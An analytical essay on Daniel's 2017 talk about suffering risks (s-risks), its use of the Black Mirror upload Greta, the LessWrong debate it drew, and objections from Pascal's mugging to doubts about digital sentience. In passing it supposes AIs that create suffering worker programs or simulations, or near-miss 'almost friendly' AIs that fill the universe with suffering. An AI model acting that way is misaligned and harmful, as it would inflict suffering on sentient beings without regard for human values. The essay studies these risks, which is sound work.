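Daniel expected people to object that a universe full of suffering is such a specific outcome that it would happen only if someone aimed for it. He agrees that such intent is very unlikely, whether in an AI with suffering as its ultimate goal or in humans who deliberately create large numbers of suffering AIs. But he thinks evil intent is only a tiny part of the problem, and that accident and conflict are more plausible routes. Under accident he includes both suffering that nobody notices and suffering that is useful to an AI.

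The "voiceless" first programs are the ones whose suffering goes unnoticed, and on stage Daniel compared them to animals rather than to complete human minds. Greta illustrates this route poorly because she is a complete human mind who can speak for herself, and Matt understands her objections.

Daniel's example of suffering that is useful to its creator is an AI that makes paperclips. Besides simulating aliens, it might create worker programs that learn through suffering, much as people learn not to touch a hot plate. Daniel calls this an accident because the AI would not act out of malice, but the word is loose, since the AI would set up the painful training itself.

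An audience member asked why a superintelligence would run minds that suffer rather than ones that feel neither good nor bad. Daniel replied that much of the recent progress in AI came from systems that learn by trial and error, using signals about how well they are doing. He didn't think the systems of 2017 were suffering to any large extent, but he worried that later, more sentient ones might still learn this way. He added that people who can't feel pain have great difficulty avoiding injury. His answer supports the claim that a learner needs some signal when it goes wrong, but not that the signal has to hurt. Tomasik had already allowed that pleasant rewards might work roughly as well.

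Agents who compete for the same resources may act in ways that make everyone worse off, even if they all dislike suffering. Daniel's example was war. Countries that wage war rarely want bloodshed for its own sake, but they fight to further their interests.

In the notes, Daniel also uses Greta to explain conflict. He writes that Matt didn't value her suffering in itself and only wanted her to obey her owner. That is true, but their quarrel isn't quite the kind of conflict he describes, because Greta has no resources to compete with and no way to hit back, and Matt loses a few seconds at most. Her case is closer to that of the paperclip maker's workers, because a much more powerful agent hurts her to get work out of her. If she illustrates one of the routes, it is the one in which suffering is useful, with a human in place of the AI.

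Towards the end of the same passage, Daniel says the story does illustrate that artificial sentience is important and that an agent without evil intent can cause severe suffering.

The story isn't evidence for the first point, because Brooker simply made his upload sentient. It only helps people see what would be at stake if uploads could feel. The second point depends on what counts as evil. Matt doesn't want Greta to suffer more than it takes to make her obey, but he hurts her knowingly and on purpose. In DiGiovanni's terms, suffering on this model would be an agential s-risk if it happened on a large enough scale, while the suffering of unnoticed programs would be an incidental one. Daniel gives better evidence when he cites wars and factory farming as real cases in which people caused enormous suffering without wanting it for its own sake.

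Daniel drew neither of these points from the story when he spoke in Boston. After asking the audience to imagine a large population of Gretas, he didn't mention her again, and his only examples of conflict were wars. In the talk, the story illustrated severe suffering and then the same suffering on a much larger scale, and the lesson about motives appears only in the notes.

### Questions and a car journey

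The first question after the talk, which several people had asked, was whether Daniel could help them visualise any s-risks other than those with AI and uploaded brains, and how they could work on a problem without a concrete sense of what it might look like. He thought the most plausible scenarios did involve artificial sentience, because software minds would be easy to create in large numbers and silicon has many efficiency advantages over biology. He also expected the worst futures to matter most, just as the worst few wars and epidemics account for most of the casualties. But he described a messier future too, in which no AI takes over suddenly and many factions use some new technology for profit without caring about the consequences, as the animal industry does today. That future has no characters like Matt and Greta and is much harder to picture.

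Daniel also addressed why anyone should care about an uploaded brain, using a well-known thought experiment from the philosophy of mind. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that does the same job, and you seem no less sentient than before. If they continue one neuron at a time until your whole brain is a computer, it is hard to find a point at which people should stop caring about you. This argument works best for a mind like Greta's, which starts as a human brain and keeps its way of processing information. It gives much less reason to care about simple worker programs that were never anything like a brain, which are the minds in Daniel's more likely scenarios.

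Someone also asked whether beings with mostly bad experiences might still prefer to exist. Daniel thought there would often be practical reasons to respect such a preference. But he believed that enough suffering could be worse than not existing, and asked whether people would rather have an hour of sleep or an hour of torture.

His practical proposals were far less dramatic than his opening. Researchers might at least ensure that an AI they fail to control doesn't create sentient simulations, though he presented this as a toy example that would probably be hard to achieve. International cooperation could make AI arms races less likely, and widening people's moral concern might lead future decision-makers to care about sentient software. He granted that donors might find s-risks too weird, but thought the work could still attract support. He described FRI as the only effective altruist organisation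 dedicated to the problem.

Daniel didn't expect to have convinced everyone that reducing s-risks was the best use of their time or money. He ended by comparing people who want to shape the far future to passengers in a car, with weather on the horizon ranging from a very bad thunderstorm to the most beautiful summer day. Some passengers care most about avoiding the storm and others about reaching the sunshine, and nobody can see far enough ahead to know where each road leads. He suggested that they compare maps and find a way to live with their disagreements without running the car off the road.

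## How did forum readers respond to the talk?

Kaj Sotala posted a link to Daniel's notes on the forum LessWrong on 20 June 2017, and the discussion underneath is the best record of how an audience responded to the case for s-risks. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, lists the link with 31 points from readers' votes and 106 comments. Eight months earlier, another member's link to Althaus and Gloor's article, which makes a similar case without a story, got 13 points and 4 comments. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, has a transcript of Daniel's talk, but the only comment there is a link to the written notes.

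It would be natural to credit Greta for the difference between 4 comments and 106. The comments themselves give little support for this.

### A plain, a peak and a pit

The most enthusiastic reader, a long-standing member who posts as cousin_it, called the notes "clearly the most important thing I've read on LW in a long time". He reasoned that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely, and asked why everyone shouldn't work on s-risks from now on. He told another commenter that the idea had come as "quite a shock".

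He pictured the superintelligent AIs that people might build as a landscape, where height represents how good the result would be. Most of it is a flat plain, where AIs simply kill everyone. A tall, thin peak represents friendly AI, and the pit around it, far deeper than the peak is high, represents AIs that are almost friendly. He had previously ignored the pit because s-risks were less likely than extinction. He now thought he should compare the pit with the peak instead, and he would prefer the plain if the pit was more likely than the peak.

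His own picture implies that he should prefer the plain much sooner than that. If the pit is a hundred times as deep as the peak is high, trying to build a friendly AI does more harm than good on average once the pit is more than a hundredth as likely as the peak. He came close to saying so later in the thread, when he suggested that one hellscape might cancel out a hundred universes in which friendly AI wins.

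Forum readers disagreed about whether a small mistake in building an AI could turn a very good outcome into a terrible one. A member called Lumifer objected that someone who narrowly misses chocolate ice cream gets strawberry, not ghost pepper extract poured into the mouth. Another member answered that, in a computer program, "return val" and "return -val" differ by a single character. A third compared driving to a shop with driving into its brick wall. These replies are good evidence that a small mistake can have a terrible result, but they don't show how often a mistake in building an AI would be of that kind, and the argument depends on that frequency.

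Wei Dai then asked cousin_it, the talk's keenest reader, whether he hadn't realised all this in 2012. cousin_it replied that he hadn't understood then how much worse the bad outcomes could be. He argued that pain alone is enough to make a future terrible, whereas people value much more than pleasure, so a good future is harder to achieve. Wei Dai couldn't find this argument in Daniel's notes, and pointed out that a good future might be harder to reach and still be as good as the worst one is bad. cousin_it said that the argument, which had made the case so strong for him, was his own. It had come to him the day before, and he wasn't sure it was true.

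### A million times worse?

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, wrote the most careful reply. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less probable than extinction risks and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. He did not show how he arrived at either figure.

Together, the two guesses mean that an hour spent on s-risks does as much good as an hour spent preventing extinction only if an s-risk is a thousand times worse than extinction. If it is a million times worse, the hour spent on s-risks does a thousand times as much good, even on Christiano's less favourable figures. He agreed that anyone who believed the million figure should be concerned mainly with s-risks.

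He rejected the figure of a million, at least for use in decisions. The figure that matters is the expected badness of an s-risk divided by the expected badness of extinction, which is easy to confuse with the expected value of the ratio between them. Suppose there is an even chance that future minds could turn resources into happiness as efficiently as into suffering. If they could, extinction would destroy far more value than it otherwise would.

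| | Loss from extinction | Loss from an s-risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness is much harder to produce than suffering | 1 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Happiness is just as easy to produce | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1 |
| Average of the two rows | About 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | About 1,000,000 |

The average ratio is about a million, but the average loss is two million from the s-risk and one million from extinction, so the s-risk is only about twice as bad in expectation. Christiano thought the chance that happiness can be produced as efficiently as suffering was probably above 25%. At exactly 25%, the s-risk is about four times as bad as extinction, even if the two million becomes two trillion. Work on preventing extinction would then do about 250 times as much good as work on preventing s-risks.

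This result depends on the unit of measurement. The table holds the badness of the suffering fixed and varies the value of a good future. Someone who instead fixed the value of a good future at one unit, and was unsure how bad suffering was by comparison, would get the million again. Christiano's choice of unit makes sense if the doubt is about what future minds will be able to enjoy. People who think no amount of happiness makes up for agony won't accept it, because they reject the second row however efficient pleasure becomes.

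Carl Shulman, whose arguments Christiano had cited, also debated this with cousin_it. cousin_it said that he would strongly oppose creating one box of pleasure and one box of pain, even if both used the same resources. Shulman suspected that people who say this compare mild pleasures with extreme pains. He agreed that, with present technology, causing pain takes fewer resources than causing pleasure. His evolutionary explanation was that animals don't try to maximise their own pain, so they needed little protection against doing so, but they did need protection against finding shortcuts to pleasure. With fine control over a nervous system, or a digital version of one, he thought pleasures could become intense enough to balance the worst pains second for second. cousin_it didn't deny that such minds were possible, but he doubted that human values would favour giving them the universe.

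Christiano also thought few of Daniel's scenarios were likely to produce "optimized suffering", meaning roughly suffering that someone sets out to make as great as possible for the resources used. Only conflict and causes nobody has thought of made sense to him as sources of it. He thought even a negative utilitarian shouldn't care about anything else. This would rule out the suffering programs that nobody notices, the paperclip maker's workers, and Greta.

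One of the 2016 article's two authors largely agreed with the description. He thought most of the pit around the peak was accidental and comparatively unoptimised, though still extremely bad compared with anything that exists today.

In the discussion of conflict, one participant claimed that almost all s-risks exist because of civilisations that hate suffering. A threat to create suffering only works on someone who hates it. Wei Dai thought it just as plausible that such civilisations reduce suffering overall, and wanted to keep humanity going until people understood ethics and decision theory well enough to tell. If the first participant is right, a story that makes more people care about tortured copies could also make them easier to blackmail.

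Christiano suggested making civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, though he considered this less urgent than alignment. He thought research on s-risks deserved some resources even from people with ordinary views about suffering and pleasure. He proposed a compromise in which everyone would spend a little time on s-risks, and suffering-focused altruists would do fewer things that tend to lead to the world's destruction. One reader accepted the compromise.

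### Old news and a suspicious definition

A member called komponisto was baffled by the excitement. He had thought s-risks were already part of the forum's conventional wisdom, and mentioned an old scandal about one class of them. He almost certainly meant Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument that a future AI might torture people who had known about it and failed to help create it. He compared the reaction to people acting as though nobody had thought of AI risk before Bostrom's book.

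Another member disagreed, saying the standard view on the forum was that if AI went wrong, everyone would probably just die. He said he had never seen anyone conclude from the scandal that s-risks needed separate work. Both members could be right, since the forum had talked about simulated hells for years as a curiosity or an embarrassment, but not as a cause people might donate to. Daniel's notes presented the same material as something to work on.

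One newcomer to philosophy, who had worked carefully through the notes point by point, wondered whether Daniel put s-risks first simply because he had defined them as the worst risks. The newcomer suspected that this was a straw man, and it was, since Daniel presents almost exactly that argument in order to reject it. The title, which calls s-risks the worst existential risks, may have contributed to the misunderstanding.

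The same reader was thinking of Thamiel rather than Greta. Thamiel is the demon who rules Hell in *Unsong*, a web novel popular on the forum, and the reader saw him as the reverse of a friendly AI. The reader argued that torturing people as expertly as he does would take a detailed understanding of human values, so an AI would have to get about 90% of the way to friendliness and then take a sharp turn. A member called Viliam answered that this is true of maximising suffering but not of causing an astronomical amount of it, which only requires filling space with people living in bad conditions and stopping them from leaving. He suggested imagining an immortal Pol Pot with space travel instead of Thamiel. The comparison with Thamiel had made s-risks look harder to bring about than they are, and the reader thanked Viliam for clearing it up.

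### The story, the name or the scale?

Only one of the 106 comments refers to the story, and none names *Black Mirror*, Greta or Matt. The commenter complained of having to scroll a very long way to find out what an s-risk was, and of having lost interest by then, mainly because "generalizing from fiction is not useful". The thread documents no other effect of the story. Tomasik pointed out that the first sentence under the title slide gives a definition. Daniel thanked the reader and added a paragraph at the top that defines s-risks and directs people who already know the term to a more detailed article. His notes still begin with a definition, before Greta appears.

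About ten comments bring up other fiction, including *Unsong*, Star Trek and *Surface Detail*, Iain Banks's novel about a war over virtual hells. cousin_it himself praised the author of *Unsong* for seeing the importance of s-risks before anyone else, because a character in the novel says effective altruists' most important task is to destroy Hell.

Daniel's comparison with factory farming drew far more objections than his story about Greta. Nobody in the thread questioned whether her treatment was bad, but a dozen comments argued about his statement that s-risks are roughly as severe as factory farming. One person quoted it with a facepalm. Another said that, to an audience that doesn't share effective altruists' views on animals, the line sounds like "arson, murder, and jaywalking". Lumifer regarded factory farming as an efficient way to produce a lot of food, and told Daniel's defenders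 they were out of touch with normal people. Gloor replied that more than half the population probably thinks factory farming is terrible, including many who aren't vegans. Tomasik pointed out that Daniel was comparing severity, not scope.

A member called casebash gave the fullest explanation of the talk's success. He had not really been aware of s-risks or of how bad they could be. He wrote that earlier articles contained similar ideas but made the point much less clearly, because they discussed energy efficiency and used strange terms such as "computronium". He probably wouldn't have read them even if he had seen the links. He thought "s-risks" was a catchy name, especially for people who already knew about x-risks, and that having it in the title helped. He also noticed that someone could read the summary, introduction and conclusion of the 2016 article without learning that its authors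 thought s-risks were much worse than x-risks.

He was describing clear language, a good name and a bold claim, and he didn't mention the story. The name alone can't explain much of the difference, because the 2016 link on the forum also had "S-Risks" in its title. Boldness is a better candidate. One of the article's authors confirmed that they had deliberately made it balanced, because he was confident in the stronger conclusion only for people who care much more about reducing suffering than about promoting happiness. He worried that the article had failed to convince more people to take s-risks seriously.

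Althaus asked cousin_it whether he had missed the 2016 article or whether it had "(catastrophically)" failed to explain the concept, since its content seemed much the same as the talk's. cousin_it answered that he had seen similar articles before, but this one was somehow the first to shake him.

That "somehow" leaves open the possibility that Greta's story had an effect. People often don't know what persuaded them, and an opening story can affect how a reader takes everything after it without the reader ever mentioning it. But cousin_it explained his change of mind in terms of scale and probability, and most of the people who argued with him wrote about those too. Their stated reasons are evidence that the argument about scale had an effect, and in casebash's case that clear framing did too. These reasons are weak evidence that the story had no effect, and they can't be used to separate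 its effect from that of everything else in the same notes.

The audience was also unusual, because readers had chosen to click on a link about existential risk, on a forum where many already believed that AI might kill everyone. Only a small part of them commented. People on the forum often argue in terms of expected value, so readers may have given the kind of reason that earns respect there. cousin_it wrote roughly one comment in six, and Daniel and his colleagues wrote some of the others. A different person posted each link, which may have affected how many people noticed it. One enthusiastic comment may account for much of the activity, since many of the others are replies to it or to those replies.

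The excitement led to little further discussion at first. LessWrong lists only three more posts on the subject up to the end of 2018, with 34, 18 and 6 comments, though the list relies on members labelling posts and may be incomplete. In May 2023, Dawn Drescher's forum post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* asked why so few people in effective altruism and AI safety prioritized s-risks. She invited readers to vote on possible answers, and the post drew 101 comments.

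## Is a fictional tortured copy a good argument for a real risk?

Daniel argued for s-risks on grounds other than Greta's story, so he wasn't quite generalising from fiction, as one forum reader complained he was. But a story can mislead people even when the speaker labels it as fiction. Some critics also object to the futures themselves, however anyone illustrates them.

### Too much like science fiction

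Longtermists sometimes describe enormous numbers of digital people living in simulations on planet-sized computers. Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, expects most people to find this vision "fantastical and bizarre". Torres is writing about simulated lives in general, but simulated torment is no easier to believe in.

Daniel admits that he first reacted in much the same way, wondering why anyone should worry about suffering on a cosmic scale when humans can't even get to Mars. His reply, drawn from psychology, is that people often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example. Nobody can recall an example of something that has never happened, so people who trust their first impression will underestimate how likely unprecedented events are.

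This is a good reason to distrust a feeling of absurdity, but it doesn't make s-risks likely. Most of the unprecedented events people have imagined never happened. The same mental shortcut is also a problem for the story. An audience that has just watched Matt break Greta's will has an example to recall, so it may raise its estimate, with no better reason than it had for the lower one.

Maciej Ceglowski raised a subtler objection to strange arguments about AI in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words that shares its title with Bostrom's book. He imagined visitors in funny robes who want help preparing for the arrival of a UFO. After an hour their argument may seem airtight, but everything else about them suggests a cult, and he thought this should count against their argument. He knew that he was easy to persuade. In his twenties he used to listen to late-night radio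 about the paranormal while driving home through the Vermont woods, and he would arrive terrified. People who know they are easily persuaded have reason to be wary of a long argument for a bizarre conclusion, even if they can't find the mistake in it.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* replies that the future has always looked bizarre from the past, and that earlier generations couldn't have pictured a city turned to ash in seconds. That is true, but it counts only the strange ideas that came true. Daniel makes a stronger argument when he points to artificial sentience and superintelligent AI, which people had other reasons to expect. Even Ceglowski accepted that the brain is ordinary, if very complicated, matter that engineers could in principle copy in electronics, though he doubted most of what Bostrom expected to follow.

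The absurdity objection is therefore not a refutation. It is a demand for evidence about those technologies, and a television episode isn't any.

### A digital hell for Pascal

The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should obey religious commands even if they think God is very unlikely to exist, because nothing is worth the risk of hell. The case for preventing s-risks looks a lot like his wager, with an AI in place of God and a simulation in place of hell.

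Daniel answers that Pascal relied on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books and had no reason to think one kind of hell more likely than another. Worries about s-risks, he says, rest on scientific theories and general knowledge of the world, which people can use to estimate how the future may unfold. He claims only that such reasoning could in principle show that the probability of s-risks isn't negligible.

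This deals with the rival hells, but not with the worry that a tiny probability could determine what people do whenever the stakes are large enough. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, agreed that the original wager fails because there might as easily be a god who admits only atheists to heaven. But he argued that an AI that calculated carefully would not find that its far-fetched scenarios cancelled out exactly. If the stakes in some of them were vast, the tiny differences left over would decide everything it did. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue in which a mugger claims to have magical powers and promises Pascal an astronomical reward. Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands over his wallet.

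Daniel could say that nobody has evidence of magical powers. That answer does not work against the mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, who takes his figures from published research. In a quiet pub, he tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He says that the brewery that makes the pub's beer also makes the only vaccine and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy him a pint.

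Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion, and the rest of the story one in a million. The chance that both are true is one in a quadrillion. But the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and if a billion people are alive at any time, about ten quadrillion lives are at stake. So the pint saves ten lives on average. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. The pint still saves a tenth of a life on average, which is good value for £2.

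The size of the future in this story is as well supported as anything in Daniel's talk. Buying the pint is ridiculous because it has so little chance of changing anything. Thornley (2026) makes this distinction for AI safety in general. The case for an action depends on the probability that it averts the disaster, and a disaster can be very likely while one person has practically no chance of preventing it. Daniel's reply to Pascal is about the probability of s-risks, so it doesn't settle the matter.

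Some made-up figures show how much depends on this. Suppose that an s-risk has a probability of one in a thousand, which matches Christiano's guess if extinction has a probability of 10%. According to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation for effective altruists, fewer than 50 people work explicitly on reducing s-risks. If 50 people cut the probability by a hundredth of its value, each one's share of the reduction would be one in five million. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that people routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks. One in five million is smaller, but still far larger than one in a quadrillion. If the 50 people cut the probability by only a millionth of its value, though, each one's share would be one in 50 billion, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

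People who study s-risks disagree about the probability too. In an interview for Sentientism, Baumann said he "would not think of S-risks as a Pascal's mugging", because factory farming already works in a similar way and something larger doesn't seem far-fetched. 80,000 Hours says the probability depends on how s-risks are defined. It expects some suffering in the future, potentially far more than has existed on Earth so far, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction.

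A simpler response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Kaj Sotala, who also wrote about s-risks, suggested this in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, though he admitted that the threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. The Center for Reducing Suffering similarly says that it would be somewhat arbitrary to draw the line at a million, a billion or a trillion to one.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of handling tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes has a drawback. Their main example is about years of happy life, but they note that it works for suffering as well. Suppose someone faces one year of suffering for certain. Ten years with a probability of 99.9% seems worse, and a hundred years with a probability of about 99.8% seems worse still. After 50,000 such steps, she faces 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of suffering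 with a probability of less than one in 10²¹. If every step made her prospects worse, the last prospect is worse than the first, and she should accept a certain year of suffering to avoid something that almost certainly won't happen.

Beckstead and Thomas call this conclusion reckless. She can avoid it by saying that at some step a tiny drop in probability matters more than any increase in suffering, a view they call timid. Or she can deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A must be worse than C. They find timidity especially hard to defend for suffering, because further years of misery don't seem to matter less as they add up.

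People who dismiss s-risks as a Pascal's mugging therefore have a puzzle of their own to solve, but the puzzle gives them a good reason to be suspicious of the imagery. A mugger gains by describing a bigger reward, as long as his victim doesn't lower the probability to match. Similarly, a speaker who makes an imaginary torment longer or crueler raises the stakes, whether or not he means to, without telling his listeners anything about how likely it is.

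### The price of detail

Everything that happens in Greta's story has a cause, which makes the story easy to follow and believe. But each detail makes the story less likely, because all of them have to be true together. The probabilities below are invented, and each one is conditional on the steps above it having happened.

| Step | Probability of this step | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
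| Engineers learn to copy human minds | 30% | 30% |
| The copies can suffer | 60% | 18% |
| People use copies as household servants | 20% | 3.6% |
| The makers break the will of copies who refuse by making them suffer | 10% | 0.36% |
| They do it with solitary confinement in speeded-up time | 10% | 0.036% |

No single step in the story is especially far-fetched, but the probability that all of them happen is about one in 2,800. A listener who finds the full story more believable than the bare statement that copies might suffer is committing the conjunction fallacy. The table also covers only a few suffering butlers, and an s-risk would require billions.

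Daniel avoided this mistake by conceding that the story wouldn't happen. Rejecting the whole class because one story is improbable is the opposite mistake. If there were a hundred stories about copies, each as improbable as Greta's and no two of which could both come true, the chance that one of them came true would be 3.6%. Adding more stories could not raise the total above 18%, because every one of them requires copies that can suffer.

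*Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) considers a broad range of simulations that people might run for research, entertainment, economic purposes, manipulation or threats. Saad, a philosopher at the Sentience Institute, says that no specific scenario stands out as especially likely. He gives a probability of about 60% that simulations containing tens of thousands of conscious minds will become feasible, provided nothing halts technological progress in the next century. If they do, he thinks there is about a 25% chance that nobody runs them on a large scale. Together, these figures imply a probability of about 45% that somebody will. They are one philosopher's judgements, and they are about conscious minds, which needn't be miserable. Still, unlike an episode of *Black Mirror*, the paper gives specific estimates that readers can dispute.

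### What if software can't suffer?

David Pearce has spent much of his career arguing for the abolition of suffering, but he thinks digital computers can't have minds. He sets out his reasons step by step in *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem* (Vinding, 2021).

Pearce starts from an ordinary feature of waking experience that philosophers call phenomenal binding. Someone watching football sees several players at once in one scene, each with a colour, a shape and a direction of movement. People with the neurological condition simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and Pearce points out that a creature with no binding at all would soon starve or get eaten.

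He then assumes physicalism, the view that physics ultimately accounts for everything that exists, including experience. On this view, a unified mind can't arise from parts that have no physical unity. A digital computer consists of separate bits, which have to stay separate for the program to run. Pearce allows that each bit might have a tiny experience, but he argues that running a program would not combine these into a single mind, however complex the program or fast the machine. He thinks the same is true of artificial neural networks, and that both would be "zombies", systems that process information but have no unified experience.

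The obvious difficulty is that a brain also consists of separate parts, about 86 billion neurons. Pearce tentatively answers that the brain binds experience through quantum coherence, in which the parts form a single physical state. He calls the idea crazy and says many researchers would think it "a ridiculous solution to a nonexistent problem", but he also says an experiment could prove it false.

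Vinding points out that people can doubt digital minds without accepting the quantum part. They may think that a mind needs some kind of physical unity and doubt that today's computers have it, while remaining undecided about which kind. He finds it hard to believe that lighthouses exchanging signals across hundreds of kilometres could together make up one mind, as the view that consciousness is just computation seems to allow. Tomasik would presumably find this easier to believe, since he takes seriously the idea that a stock exchange might be conscious.

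Pearce's argument also challenges Daniel's thought experiment about surgeons who replace neurons with chips. On Pearce's view, either the chips can't do the neurons' job or the patient's unified experience ends at some point in the operation, whatever the patient continues to say. The thought experiment can't show that Pearce is wrong, because it assumes that only the neurons' job matters.

Pearce agrees with his opponents that nobody knows for certain that minds can't emerge from software, and says that his conclusion depends on physicalism. More recently, on his website HedWeb, he still described systems such as large language models as zombies, but added that he might be "catastrophically wrong". His argument is a good reason to lower the probability of digital suffering, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

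If Pearce is right, Matt has not frightened anyone, because the copy of Greta cannot suffer, and a billion copies could not either. Most scenarios in which an AI creates suffering programs would fail for the same reason. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that other routes to an s-risk would remain, such as animal farming or an oppressive government on a much larger scale. Pearce himself thinks that certain networks of living neurons grown in a laboratory could suffer, and he worries about the "reckless" development of such "mini-brains". A speaker who wants an example to which his objection doesn't apply could use one of these, or a farmed hen.

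Some philosophers think software might deserve moral consideration even if it isn't conscious. Mogensen, whom Qureshi and Wiblin interviewed in December 2025, defends this possibility. It does little to support an argument from a fictional tortured copy to a real s-risk, because an s-risk is by definition a risk of suffering.

### The victim who can talk

If software can instead suffer, Greta is an odd choice of victim by the s-risk writers' own account. Daniel describes "voiceless" programs, and the Center for Reducing Suffering imagines trillions of digital minds that can't speak up for themselves, whereas Greta argues with her jailer in fluent English.

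Someone who comes to care about s-risks because of a fictional tortured copy may have learned only that a person can exist inside a computer. They might campaign for laws to protect human uploads and consider the problem solved. Sotala and Gloor worried that the designers of an AI might make much the same mistake.

In Tomasik's dialogue for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Alice asks why she shouldn't just care about humans and perhaps some animals, and forget about suffering subroutines. Brian says she can, and that people might decide to do so after reflection. But he adds that if people care about a mind partly because of its processes, they need a reason to ignore the same processes elsewhere. He also draws a comparison with the news, where reporters and readers give far more attention to the killing of a rich American than to that of a poor African, though the African is harmed no less.

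The dialogue also contains a possible defence of Greta, though Tomasik wasn't writing about persuasion. He observes that once something has people's attention, they start to notice what is near it. When your leg itches, you may also notice a breeze on it. After a police incident at a pool party in McKinney, Texas, made the news in 2015, other stories about the town became national headlines. Greta might similarly lead people to consider stranger minds that they would otherwise never have thought about.

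Another, better reason to start with a human copy like Greta is that her suffering would be easier to establish than that of other digital minds. Saad thinks a whole-brain simulation could work so much like the original that people would have grounds for believing it conscious. Nobody has comparable grounds for believing that a simple worker program is conscious. Greta is still a poor guide to who the victims would be.

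A speaker still has to extend the audience's concern from the fictional copy to other victims. The forum's argument about factory farming gives no sign that her story did this, though those readers probably already had opinions about chickens.

### Slaves and copies

Daniel refers to the person Greta has to obey as her "owner". 80,000 Hours, like Sotala and Gloor, cites slavery as a precedent for s-risks, and lists it beside factory farming and wild animal suffering.

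Slavery shows that people have tolerated enormous suffering when it was profitable and the victims had no power. This precedent is relevant even if uploads resemble slaves in no other way, and it is a sound reply to anyone who thinks large-scale cruelty requires unusually cruel people.

Saying that an upload *is* a slave is a bigger claim, because it assumes that she can suffer, that she is a person with a right to refuse, and that she is someone other than the customer whose mind the company copied. Torres and Ceglowski criticize other points, so objections to this comparison have to challenge those assumptions.

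The assumption about suffering is the most vulnerable. If Pearce is right, Greta is a household appliance that feels nothing. Nobody had a comparable excuse to doubt that the people traders shipped across the Atlantic could suffer, because they were human. Their descendants could reasonably object to comparing a known atrocity to a speculative one. A defender can answer that the comparison is conditional, and that owning an upload would be a similar wrong if uploads could feel. That answer works only as long as the speaker keeps stating the condition.

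One reason to consider the copy a separate person is that she and the real Greta have different experiences from the moment the copy wakes up, and the real Greta feels none of the confinement. The company might still say that the copy is only working for herself, since the real Greta paid for her and the copy presumably remembers wanting a perfect servant. But most people would refuse to hold someone to an earlier agreement to become a slave.

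The comparison also includes a wrong unrelated to s-risks. Suppose the company edited the copy so that she loved making toast. She would no longer suffer, but many people would still think it wrong to own her, and perhaps worse to have altered her so that she stopped objecting. S-risks concern only suffering, so someone who cared about nothing else might welcome the edit. Some of what an audience recoils from in Greta's servitude would therefore remain in a future without suffering.

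### Fixing the drains

Torres also writes that critics "might well charge" that focusing on digital people in the far future diverts attention from the problems of actual human beings. Torres has some sympathy with the charge, and asks who, in a world of wars, mass migration and collapsing ecosystems, cares how many digital people might exist a billion years from now.

"Enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities are the hallmark of AI alarmism," Ceglowski said. He argued that malaria and war can never compete once trillions of real and simulated beings are at stake. He compared this with life under communism, where the authorities excused present shortages by promising that everyone would be comfortable once they had fixed the world. He wanted people in his industry to worry about surveillance and who gains power from machine learning, and he quoted a saying that if everybody contemplates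 the infinite instead of fixing the drains, many will die of cholera.

Ceglowski told his own story about a simulated atrocity to mock the idea that everyone might be living in a simulation. A historian of the future wants to know what would have happened if Hitler had captured Moscow, so she simulates the Second World War in such detail that the people in it are conscious. Her university's ethics board won't let her turn the simulation off, although she has already simulated the Holocaust. But the joke about the ethics board works only if conscious people in a computer would matter. An s-risk researcher would also question the board's decision to approve the project.

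Torres had in mind the huge populations of digital people whom longtermists hope for, and Ceglowski quoted a passage in which Bostrom measures such people's happiness in oceans of teardrops. Neither was attacking s-risks, but the objection also applies to the case for preventing them, which uses the same large numbers with suffering in place of happiness.

The usual defence against the charge of distraction is that if fewer than 50 people work on s-risks, they can't be taking much away from work on malaria. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that s-risks deserve proportional weight and needn't eclipse every other moral concern. This defence is fair for now, but advocates such as Daniel also treat the field's small size as a reason to move more people and money into it, and these would have to be drawn from other uses. Whether that would be a distraction or a good decision depends on how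 likely s-risks are and how much anyone can do about them.

In the forum discussion of Daniel's talk, the main rival for people's effort was preventing human extinction. If Greta distracted his own audience from anything, it was probably from another catastrophe that hadn't happened yet.

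## What do experiments say about vivid stories of suffering?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that tells one audience about a tortured upload, gives another the same argument without the story, and compares what the two believe and do afterwards. The existing evidence is indirect. A little of it concerns attitudes to machines, and the rest concerns hungry children, vaccines and invented disasters, so applying any of it to Greta's story requires inference.

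### Sympathy for machines

Some experimenters have asked people about mistreating artificial minds. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), 519 people considered a robot "indistinguishable from humans, both physically and mentally" and rated how wrong it would be to harm it, let it die, exploit it or force it into decisions against its will. Matt does most of this to the copy of Greta in the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas". But the participants judged general statements, not a story about one robot spending six months in solitary confinement, so their ratings can't show how a harrowing story would affect people's judgments.

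*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants read one of two matched sets of facts about an AI called Corion. The sets differed in what they said about its feelings, emotions and moods. Both groups then read the same description of Corion's workday and rated how people ought to treat it. This design can measure the effect of telling people that a machine feels, which is one element of such a story, but Greta's story also includes a plot, a captor and months of misery.

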